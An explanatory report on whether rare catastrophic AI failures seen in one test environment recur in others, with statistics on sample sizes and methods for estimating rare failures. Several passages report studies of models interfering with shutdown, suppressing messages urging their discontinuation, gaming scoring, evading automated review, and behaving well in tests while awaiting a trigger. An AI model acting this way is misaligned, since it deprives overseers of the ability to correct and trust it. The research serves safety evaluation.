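# Whether rare catastrophic failures of AI systems carry over from one test environment to another

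## What does it mean for a rare failure to carry over?

Developers and outside researchers test AI systems in simulations and staged scenarios. A language model may handle an invented company's email, command one side in a wargame or play a citizen of a simulated town. Most of these tests end without serious harm, but a few end in a nuclear launch, a collapsed society or an act of sabotage. How much weight these failures deserve depends partly on whether they would also happen in a test built by someone else.

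A finding carries over when it reappears in a separately designed environment. "Finding" can mean at least four things, and a hypothetical example helps distinguish them.

Suppose a team builds a simulation of a regional power grid and has three models, A, B and C, take turns controlling it. The environment is everything a model encounters there: the task, the rules, the tools, any other agents, the prompts and the scoring of outcomes. A run is one complete pass through the environment. A catastrophic outcome is one that is severe and irreversible within the environment. Before the first run, the team defines this as a blackout from which the simulated grid cannot restart. Each model completes 1,000 runs. A causes 12 blackouts, B causes 4 and C causes 1, so their failure rates (the share of runs in which the defined failure occurs) are 1.2%, 0.4% and 0.1%. These 17 runs form the tail, the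 rarest and most severe part of the distribution of outcomes. In all 17, the model had switched off a protective system to keep power flowing. The team had set a fixed output target in half of the runs, and 15 of the 17 blackouts occurred in that half.

A second team then builds a simulated chemical plant without copying the first team's scenarios, prompts or scoring. In this plant, a catastrophe is a toxic release that nothing in the simulation can undo. The two teams share only the three models, the number of runs and the plan to set an output target half the time.

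### Occurrence, order, rate and conditions

Someone who says that the grid result "generalises" to the plant may mean that the same kind of failure occurs there at all, that the models rank in the same order, that the failure rate is similar, or that the same conditions trigger the failure. The table gives four possible results from the plant, and exactly one of these claims holds in each.

| Result | A | B | C | How the catastrophes came about | Catastrophes in runs with a target |
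|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 12 | 4 | 1 | Protection switched off | 15 of 17 |
| Plant: only the kind of failure recurs | 40 | 95 | 160 | Protection switched off | 148 of 295 |
| Plant: only the order recurs | 160 | 95 | 40 | Sensor readings forged | 148 of 295 |
| Plant: only the overall rate recurs | 1 | 4 | 12 | Sensor readings forged | 9 of 17 |
| Plant: only the conditions recur | 40 | 95 | 160 | Sensor readings forged | 255 of 295 |

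The counts represent true long-run frequencies. In a real study, a difference of 4 failures versus 1 in 1,000 runs would be too small to show that B and C have different failure rates.

The claims partly depend on each other. If each model's own rate carried over exactly, the order of the models would too. The row on rates avoids this only because it compares the overall rate across the three models (17 in 3,000 both times). Whether the kind of failure carries over also depends heavily on how broadly it is described. Switching off a protective system and forging a sensor reading are different acts, but both defeat a safeguard, and under that broader description the same kind of failure recurs in every row. A researcher who chooses the description after seeing the results can nearly always find one that fits. This is one reason for pre-registration, which means recording the definitions and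 analysis, with a date, before seeing the data.

In real results, too, some aspects of behaviour can carry over while others do not. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave ten language models vague instructions such as "Do what you want" in four simulated public-service offices, and compared their conduct with 1,000 runs of the same models in a nearly empty sandbox from earlier research. The models produced a document or set themselves a task in 18.7% of the open-ended office runs and 16.0% of the sandbox runs. Their ranking on this measure was largely preserved, with a Spearman correlation of 0.79 (1 means identical rankings and -1 means reversed ones). Yet individual models' rates changed by up to 21.6 percentage points, some rising and others falling, and these changes mostly cancelled out in the average. The models' ranking by how often they read the records before acting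 was barely preserved (0.19). Turns in which a model probed the limits of its environment fell from 0.87 to 0.34 per run.

None of this behavior is catastrophic. The probing in the offices was mostly reasoning about blocked software imports, and the sandbox measure of reading was based on two files, so the 0.19 may partly reflect poor measurement. The two settings also shared tools and prompts, so they differ less from each other than the grid and the plant do.

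The order of models from safest to least safe can also reverse between environments. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examines models during reinforcement learning, which trains them by rewarding success at a task. Greater size and capability made models safer in one environment but enabled more harmful exploitation in another. Removing one feature at a time showed that the difference came from the role the environment gave the model and from hints that its scoring could be gamed.

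Claims about conditions concern a change in the failure rate, whatever its level. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that such changes are the better guide to new situations. Their example is a model that seldom interferes with its own shutdown. It may have little tendency towards self-preservation, or little tendency to interfere with any process that people have set up. Both explanations fit the same low rate, but they predict different behaviour when a threat to the model does not look like a shutdown. Varying whether interference would affect the outcome helps to distinguish between the two explanations.

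They measure such effects in odds, the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure. On that scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, since each roughly doubles the odds. In the last row of the table, the output target multiplies the odds of catastrophe at the plant by about 7.5, as it did on the grid, although catastrophes are 17 times as common at the plant. If the target had multiplied the odds at the plant by only 1.5, the direction of the effect would have carried over but not its size. Political scientists treat generalizing the direction and generalizing the size as separate aims, which *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) lists as sign generalization and effect generalization.

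The evidence from Järviniemi and colleagues mostly concerns whether a given feature raises or lowers the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. They varied 12 features across 11 environments and 23 models, collecting 628,653 samples to measure conduct such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. Giving the model a goal, or setting its goal against the humans', increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Other features had less consistent effects. Irrelevant filler content in the environment raised the rate for Anthropic's models, lowered it for Meta's and barely changed it for Google's. The 92% figure is a promising sign of carry-over but does not yet demonstrate it, because one team built all 11 environments and some were variations on a single scenario.

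### From a repeated study to real use

The more a test changes, the more surprising it is when a finding recurs. The smallest change is replication, which repeats a study in the same environment with new runs. For example, the grid team could run its three models another 1,000 times each. Agreement would show that the first result was not luck, but not whether the blackouts came from something general about the models or from an oddity of that simulated grid.

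A variant changes part of the environment and keeps the rest. The grid team might rename the power stations, reword the instructions or give the models a longer memory. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that conclusions about simulated societies should survive reasonable changes like these. Persona or memory formats that look interchangeable to a researcher may not be equivalent for a language model, and small differences can compound as agents interact. Failing this test casts doubt on a finding, but passing it adds only modest support. In Kozachek and Srivastava's four offices, which shared a template, tools and prompts, the frequency of each type of outcome varied by no more than three percentage points.

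Variants can also mislead when their designers have tuned the original. Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their tests and had to alter them until some appeared. Suppose a team does this with a scenario in which the model faces replacement, then removes only the threat. The rate of unsanctioned behaviour will probably fall, because the team selected the original for its unusually high rate, and the fall will look like evidence of self-preservation. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing each alteration on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. They still doubt how well results from environments built to bring out bad conduct extend to more natural ones.

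A separately designed environment, such as the chemical plant, removes the shared choices but makes it harder to explain why results differ between environments. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) distinguishes four respects in which a causal finding may or may not extend: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. A careful variant changes one of them. The plant changes the treatment (a differently worded target), the outcome (a toxic release) and the context together, so if the effect of the target disappears, we can't tell from that result alone which change was responsible.

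Real use differs even more from the original test environment. Nobody designs it as a whole, the people and tasks keep changing, and the harm is no longer confined to a simulation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single study as informative about one configuration, and warns that study conditions often differ greatly from deployment.

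Scientists do not agree on names for these steps. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "replicability" for consistent results across studies that ask the same question with their own data, and "generalizability" for results that apply in other contexts or populations. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, argue that because no study repeats another exactly, a study counts as a replication if either result would change one's confidence in the original claim. If only a success would change that confidence, the study is a test of generalizability, and a failed test at most shows a limit on where the claim applies.

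Their example is Otto Loewi's experiment on frog hearts, which showed that nerves signal by chemical means. Other researchers failed to repeat it because Loewi had used winter frogs and they had used summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently to the chemical. The failed attempts had looked like evidence against the claim but turned out to reveal a condition on it. The grid team could similarly reply that a plant is not a grid. That may be correct, but it is much more convincing if the team said beforehand where it expected the finding to hold.

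### Two senses of rare

A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because an input triggers it only occasionally. The second kind is possible because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model's response to a given query shows the failure.

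Take two more invented models, each with a failure rate of 0.1%. Model X fails every time on one query in a thousand and never on the others. Model Y has an elicitation probability of 0.1% on every query. If $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$, the chance of at least one failure across $n$ queries, each sampled once, is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. For 1,000 queries drawn at random, it is about 63% for both models. They also define a "behavior frequency", the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold at one half, it is 0.1% for X and zero for Y. Repeating a query that has just caused a failure also distinguishes the models. Over 100 repeats, X fails every time, while Y most likely never does.

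X's failure can reappear in a second environment only if the second team happened to include the trigger, however many runs they do. Y's failure should appear there given enough runs, as long as its small chance of occurring does not depend on the environment. Most real failures are probably somewhere between these two cases. The distinction is also less clear in a long run, because a chance choice early on can lead the model into a situation where failure is nearly certain.

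The probability of a rare failure means little until someone states which inputs it covers. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines tail risk as the probability $P_{x\sim D}(C(M(x)))$, where $D$ is a distribution of inputs, $M(x)$ is what the model does with input $x$, and $C$ detects catastrophic behaviour, meaning behaviour that must never occur in the real world. Two teams that build separate test environments choose different distributions $D$, so the same model can have a different tail risk in each.

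A red team, which looks for inputs that make a system fail, may try a great many and still miss the few that cause catastrophic failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that random sampling has the same weakness, because it takes too many samples to find even one example of a rare output. Jones and colleagues can forecast failures at query volumes well beyond those they test, but they assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which is not the case when the environment changes.

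### Situation-generalization

A judgment that a model is safe covers more situations than the ones it was tested in. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) uses the term situation-generalization for the assumption that a model's observed behaviour can be extended, with sufficient confidence, to the relevant real-world situations. The paper mainly criticizes questionnaire-style tests, which describe a scenario in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. These tests also assume that a model's answers match what it does once it has tools and memory. Situation-generalization is the broader assumption, and most assessments of AI systems depend on it, including tests in which the model actually acts.

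They argue that an AI agent needs more safety testing than a car. A few tests are enough for a car because it behaves in much the same way across the situations it meets, but we can't assume this of a system whose behaviour is as complex as a current AI agent's. There are also very many relevant situations, since they include any in which someone might realistically deploy the agent and it could do harm.

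Safety adds another difficulty because a few strong deviations can change the overall verdict. Suppose a model behaves well in 9,999 of 10,000 kinds of situation but causes an irreversible disaster in the remaining one. It is unsafe despite its almost perfect average score. If two teams each test it in 100 kinds of situation, picked independently and at random, there is about a 98% chance that both miss the dangerous one. Their results would then agree, but this agreement would be almost no evidence that the model never causes a disaster.

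Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that the evidence now available seems too limited to warrant generalisations about broad propensities such as safety. Their argument is hard to answer when the verdict is "safe", although it rests on general considerations rather than a measurement of how much behaviour varies between situations. It is weaker against narrower claims. It can be true across many environments that model A fails more often than model C, or that an output target raises the odds of failure, even if nobody has found the worst case in any of them. A verdict of "unsafe" also needs less support than a verdict of "safe", because it is enough to find one kind of situation that reliably produces disaster and in which people will actually use the system.

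## How many runs does it take to see a rare failure twice?

Testers have to see a system fail before they can call it unsafe. When failures are rare, they may well see a failure in one test environment and none in another, even if the failure rate is the same in both.

Take a model that causes 3 catastrophes in 300 runs of one environment and none in 100 runs of another. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, a single run avoids failure with probability $1-p$ and all $n$ runs avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

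$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

This is the aggregate risk defined by Jones and colleagues when every run has the same probability of failure. For $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 100 it is 63%, which leaves a 37% chance of seeing no failures. So the lack of failures in the second environment does not show that they can't happen there.

The expected number of failures, $np$, is easy to confuse with the chance of seeing at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is only 63%, because some days have two or more.

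### What a clean result rules out

A result of zero failures still puts a ceiling on the rate. The usual convention is to ask how high $p$ could be before a clean result became a 5% event. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system doesn't fail in 100 runs, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, a result statisticians call the rule of three. That is three times the rate measured in the first environment.

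The rule of three applies to published safety results too. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a test in which Schoen and colleagues (2025) found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. The true rate could still be about 0.11%. They also cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a figure of 0.0% for attempts to get around automatic review. Such a figure is more reassuring when it is based on more samples, since 0 out of 500 leaves a true rate of 0.6% plausible, while 0 out of 50,000 leaves 0.006%.

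The 37% in the worked example also needs some care, because it treats 1% as the true rate in the first environment. Three failures can't establish that. A standard 95% interval for 3 in 300 runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, and across that range the chance of a clean 100 runs falls from 82% to 5%. There is a way to compare the environments without assuming any particular rate. If the two rates are equal and 3 of the 400 runs fail, the chance that all three fall among the first 300 is

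$$\frac{300}{400}\times\frac{299}{399}\times\frac{298}{398}\approx 42\%.$$

With these numbers of runs and a clean second environment, the first environment would have needed 11 failures to bring that chance below 5%.

The clean result is weak evidence that the failure did not carry over. It is about 2.7 times as likely if the failure never happens in the second environment as it is if the failure happens in 1% of runs. Someone who already had good reason to expect the failure should barely change their mind.

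Even when failures carry over perfectly, small samples from the two environments often seem to disagree. If the failure rate is 1% in both environments and each gets 100 runs, there is a 40% chance that both show at least one failure and a 46% chance that only one does. The following figures assume independent runs. The last column uses the conventional standard of an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

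| True failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Runs in each of two environments for a 95% chance that both show one | Runs in each environment to tell the rate from one ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 366 | about 1,060 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,675 | about 10,650 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,760 | about 106,600 |

The last column comes from the standard formula for comparing two proportions,

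$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, known as the power of the test. To tell 1% from 0.1%, a team needs roughly 1,000 runs in each environment, in which it should expect about 10 failures and 1 failure. The formula is slightly optimistic with counts this small. An exact test on 1,000 runs each would detect the difference about three times in four.

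Telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.1% rate takes 1,000 runs, even though 300 runs without a failure are enough to rule out 1%. The extra runs are necessary because a second environment with a true rate of 0.1% still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 runs, and because the first environment's rate is uncertain as well. Smaller differences take many more runs, and telling 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700 in each environment.

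### Runs that share a scenario

These numbers assume that every run is independent. In practice a team might write 20 scenarios and run each one 50 times, and runs of the same scenario tend to go well or badly together. If there are $m$ runs per scenario and $r$ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, the variance of the measured failure rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

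$$1+(m-1)r.$$

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the total number of runs by it gives the number of independent runs they are worth.

Suppose a model fails in 20% of runs in one out of every 20 scenarios, and never in the others. Its overall failure rate is 1%. The correlation $r$ is the variance of the failure rate across scenarios divided by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0019/0.0099, or about 0.19. For 20 scenarios with 50 runs each, the design effect is about 10.4, so the 1,000 runs estimate the overall failure rate about as precisely as 96 independent runs would.

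A direct calculation gives a similar result. The probability that twenty randomly chosen scenarios include no dangerous ones is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. A thousand runs on those scenarios would therefore show no failures about as often as 100 independent runs would. Someone who saw no failures and applied the rule of three to all 1,000 runs would conclude that the failure rate was below 0.3%, when the true rate was more than three times that.

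Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 200 scenarios, with five runs each, lowers the design effect to about 1.8 and the chance of a clean result to about 0.1%. Extra runs of the original 20 scenarios help very little, because as $m$ grows, those scenarios approach the equivalent of only $20/r$, or about 104, independent runs. Nobody knows $r$ in advance, and a handful of failures is too few to estimate it, so it is safer to write more scenarios and run each of them fewer times.

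### Forecasting from the worst queries

Several teams have looked for ways to learn about rare failures without sampling until they occur. Jones and colleagues start from the observation that a query may have a small probability of eliciting a failure even if every response to it so far has been harmless. This probability varies between queries, and the pattern among the highest values in a small test set can indicate how high the probability will be for the worst query in a much larger set.

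They draw between 100 and 1,000 queries from a distribution and measure each one's elicitation probability $p$. Then they convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, and keep the ten highest scores. To these ten points they fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of queries at or above it. If the line has slope $a$ (which is negative) and intercept $b$, the score that one query in $n$ should reach satisfies $\log(1/n)=a\psi+b$, so

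$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the top 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top 1 in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Taking ten times as many queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from $-6$ to $-4$. If the straight-line assumption holds, each further tenfold increase does the same. The exponent becomes about $-2.67$ for the top 1 in 10,000 and $-1.78$ for the top 1 in 100,000, giving probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. From 1,000 queries in which nothing went wrong, we would therefore predict that the top query in 100,000 fails about once in 60 attempts.

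The justification for the line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many draws follows one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, whose upper tail is straight on this scale. They support this choice with an analogy to the scaling laws of model training and with the fit to their data, but they don't prove that elicitation probabilities must behave this way.

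The main experiment used up to 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 of them. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If these averages weight every forecast equally, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by over three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, so the errors were small in absolute terms. An underestimate makes a model seem safer than it is, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

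Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model is enough to calculate it. A real failure can take many forms, so a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and checked them for a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above one half but a later query did, the forecast correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

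They also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The errors were again small, averaging 0.06 orders of magnitude. But answering a multiple-choice question is very different from acting in a run. More generally, the method bases every forecast on ten points, so a different draw of test queries can move the line considerably.

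### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues address a different problem, measuring a single query's elicitation probability when that probability is very small. They use importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They sample from another distribution in which the event is common, then correct the estimate for the change in distribution.

Suppose a model gives a certain harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, and an altered version gives the same response once in five. The altered version is 2,000 times as likely to produce it, so each occurrence should count as 1/2,000 of a failure. In 500 samples the altered model produces about 100 harmful responses, which add up to 0.05 of a failure. Dividing by 500 gives back the original rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely have produced nothing. In general, for $k$ responses $x_i$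 sampled from the altered model $q$, the estimate for the original model $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise.

To build the altered model, the researchers compare the original's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests and find a direction that corresponds to refusing. Partly removing that direction makes the model comply more often. A model altered too strongly writes responses unlike the original's, which makes the correction unreliable. The researchers therefore either blend the two models' predictions for each token (a word or piece of a word), or have the altered model write only the opening of the response and the original write the rest. They choose the settings using a pilot on 10% of the queries.

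One study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they gave only their most likely response. With 10,000 samples per request, Llama answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%. Importance sampling matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

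Those direct counts are imprecise for rare failures. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 occurs once on average in 10,000 samples, but 37% of such sets contain none. Even 10 failures in 10,000 are compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their rarest comparisons are noisy, and they excluded requests with a direct count of zero from the main comparison. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on a second model to judge which responses are harmful.

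The most serious weakness is what Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, where the altered model hardly ever writes the particular failures that the original model tends to write. Most batches then miss these failures, and the estimate comes out far too low. Occasionally one appears with an enormous weight, and the estimate jumps far too high. The problem grows with response length because the weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches multiply. This is a concern for simulated workplaces and societies, where a run may involve many thousands of tokens.

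They reduce the problem by training the altered model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, 128 samples were enough to bring 95% of repeated estimates within a factor of about 16 on average. They could check estimates for events as rare as 1 in a billion because they chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of a particular token, but the probability of a catastrophe in a simulated company can't be established that way.

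Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards partly written responses that seem likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal representations. They therefore don't need to construct an altered model to sample from, but the gain in efficiency depends on how well those representations predict the failure early in a response.

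### Extrapolating between two models

The claim of 30 times fewer runs comes from Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They also use a less safe model, but they measure how fast the failure disappears as they shift that model back toward the original.

Their two models are Qwen 3 4B and a less safe version of it with the refusal direction removed. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit. They mix the two models' logits using a weight $\alpha$, where $\alpha=0$ is the less safe model and $\alpha=1$ is the original. They start near $\alpha=1$ and lower $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05, taking 10 samples at each step, until the mixed model complies with a harmful request at least half the time. They then raise $\alpha$ again, taking up to 100 samples per step, until compliance disappears. Finally, they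 fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to $\alpha=1$.

For example, if compliance were 30% at $\alpha=0.4$, 10% at 0.5 and 3% at 0.6, it would fall by a factor of about three for each 0.1 increase in $\alpha$. Extending that trend to the original model would give a rate of roughly 0.03%, which would take thousands of ordinary samples to see reliably.

The factor of 30 comes from a test of how well methods rank requests, not how accurately they estimate that rate. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that had produced no compliance in 100 samples and tested how well each method separated those that produced some in 100,000 samples from those that produced none. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen request of the first kind above a randomly chosen one of the second. By this measure, their method did as well as direct sampling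 with up to 30 times fewer samples. A method could rank requests well and still get every rate wrong by the same factor.

It also beat importance sampling, though they sampled directly from the less safe model, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use. They acknowledge that the method requires a second model in which the failure is more common, and that the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold in other settings.

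Reichherzer and colleagues provide better evidence about the accuracy of the rates. They use Qwen3-8B from before and after training to write more secure code, and amplify the failure by reversing the change made by that training. One batch of 1,024 labelled samples from the amplified model gives both its failure rate and the slope of the line, because the slope equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the sampled failures change along the path. In 37 of 41 test cases, their estimate fell within a factor of three of an independent direct count, including some cases with rates below 1 in 10,000. The new work is not fully independent of the earlier method, since Reichherzer and colleagues thank Pernice and Aranguri for contributing to the new work's early development.

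In their comparison of extrapolation with importance sampling, importance sampling with a labelled pilot was the most accurate when a failure could take only one basic form, such as an insecure way of comparing two passwords. It was sometimes far off when the models wrote whole functions, which can fail in several ways. In one case the amplified model produced none of the forms of failure that appeared in the direct count, and the importance sampling estimate was less than 2% of the true rate. Extrapolation came within a third of the true rate in that case, but elsewhere one of its estimates was five times too high and another was about eight times too low. Catastrophes in an open-ended simulation can probably take many forms, so the whole-function cases seem the better guide to them.

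### What a forecast needs in order to survive a new environment

None of the three approaches extrapolates from one environment to another. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a few queries to many more from the same source. Angell and colleagues extrapolate from an altered model to the original on the same query, and Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate along a path between two models on the same prompt.

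Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that adversaries adapt and users put models to new uses. They still hope that past queries represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest building test sets from earlier usage. Deployment simulation extends this idea by regenerating replies to real past conversations. This may help forecast failures in a product that already has users, but it does not help predict whether failures in a simulated grid will carry over to a simulated chemical plant.

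Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and not trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19% on the most harmful rewording.

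Such examples overstate the typical change, because they use the worst of 25 versions. Under-coverage may also have made some of the lowest estimates too low. The high estimates are more reliable, since direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings quickly produce harmful responses. If rewording can change the rate this much, a rate measured on one team's prompts is unlikely to apply unchanged to another's.

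The same experiment also produced some accurate predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to a test set and used them to predict how likely the remaining 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk. But because each request had 25 versions, divided at random, almost every query in the remaining 70% was a rewording of one in the test set. The result therefore supports forecasting across new wordings of familiar requests. Holding out whole topics would have been a harder test, and using a separately designed set of requests would have been harder still.

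It helps to write down what a forecast across environments would require. Let $D_1(x)$ and $D_2(x)$ be the shares of situation $x$ in the two environments, and $p(x)$ the chance that the model fails in it. The failure rate in the second environment is

$$\sum_x D_2(x)\,p(x)=\sum_x D_1(x)\,\frac{D_2(x)}{D_1(x)}\,p(x).$$

This is importance sampling again, applied to situations instead of responses. It works only if every situation that causes failures in the second environment also occurs in the first, and if we know how much more or less common each one is in the second than in the first. The model must also fail at the same rate in a given situation in both environments.

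In the invented power grid, the three models caused 15 blackouts in 1,500 runs with a fixed output target (1%) and 2 in 1,500 runs without one (0.13%). If the chemical-plant team set a target in 90% of its runs instead of half, the formula would predict a failure rate of 0.91% there, compared with 0.57% on the grid. That forecast is correct only if runs with an output target are equally dangerous in both environments. Two separately designed environments share almost no literal text, so $x$ has to stand for a broad type of situation, which can obscure what triggers the failure. The experiment with reworded requests gives reason to doubt that the rates within such types will match.

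A forecast from the worst queries also depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the second environment contains the same dangerous situations ten times as often. Its top 1 query in 10,000 would then be as bad as the first environment's top 1 in 100,000, and the line fitted to the first environment would still give the right answer after correcting for that factor of ten. If the second environment contains a new kind of danger, the line provides no information about it.

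*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* estimates low probabilities partly because a shift in distribution can make worst-case failures much more likely. For the small models it studies, importance sampling over inputs did better than modelling internal activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that one activation-based method can give biased estimates because it splits activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, when they may be only uncorrelated. Both works still estimate probabilities under a stated distribution of inputs.

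Alignment Research Center goes further and warns that an estimate for a fixed distribution may provide very little information about catastrophes in practice. Its researchers suggest adding noise to widen the distribution, although the catastrophic inputs this adds may be unrealistic. They also suggest treating a red team's whole procedure for generating inputs as the distribution, and estimating the procedure's chance of success even when the team has found nothing. Neither idea handles a model that behaves well in tests and waits for a particular opportunity. If the model waits for an input that it can recognise but the testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, their distribution will not include that input.

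A more modest use of these methods, which looks promising, is to apply the same method separately in each environment and compare the two estimates. This avoids forecasting from one environment to the other. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that their technique would work on any test that a run either passes or fails, including multi-turn conversations, though their experiments cover only responses to single prompts. If the technique also needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for whole runs, telling a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01% might take 500 to 1,100 runs in each environment, compared with more than 10,000 by direct counting.

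The estimates would still be imprecise. If each could be wrong by a factor of three, two environments with identical failure rates can appear to differ by a factor of nine. A tenfold difference would therefore be barely detectable, and a twofold difference would be undetectable. No number of runs in two environments can show how much failure rates vary among all the environments someone might have built, because the sample contains only two environments.

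## Do safety rankings of models hold from one test to another?

Two tests can give different failure rates for every model and still rank the models in the same order. Someone choosing between models may need only the ranking.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two orders agree. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides a small example of such a comparison. Five models answered the same 70 questions, each of which tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with an opinion the user has expressed. The models answered in two formats, multiple choice and open-ended. The percentages are the shares of answers that were not sycophantic.

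| Model | Listed answers | Rank | Own words | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 1 | 60.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 2 | 75.0% | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 3 | 48.6% | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 4 | 53.6% | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 5 | 29.3% | 5 | 0 |

If $d$ is a model's difference in rank and $n$ is the number of models, the correlation (without ties) is

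$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 4}{5\times 24} = 0.8.$$

Eight of the ten possible pairs of models are in the same order in both formats. With only five models, though, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time, because 8 of the 120 possible orderings match the first list at least this well.

The correlation also doesn't account for the size of the gaps between models' scores. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points when choosing from listed answers and trailed it by 15 when answering in its own words, a substantial reversal. The swap between DeepSeek and Mistral lowers $\rho$ by the same amount, although they were only five points apart when answering in their own words, a gap that could easily be luck with 140 answers from each model.

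### Ordinary chats and staged audits

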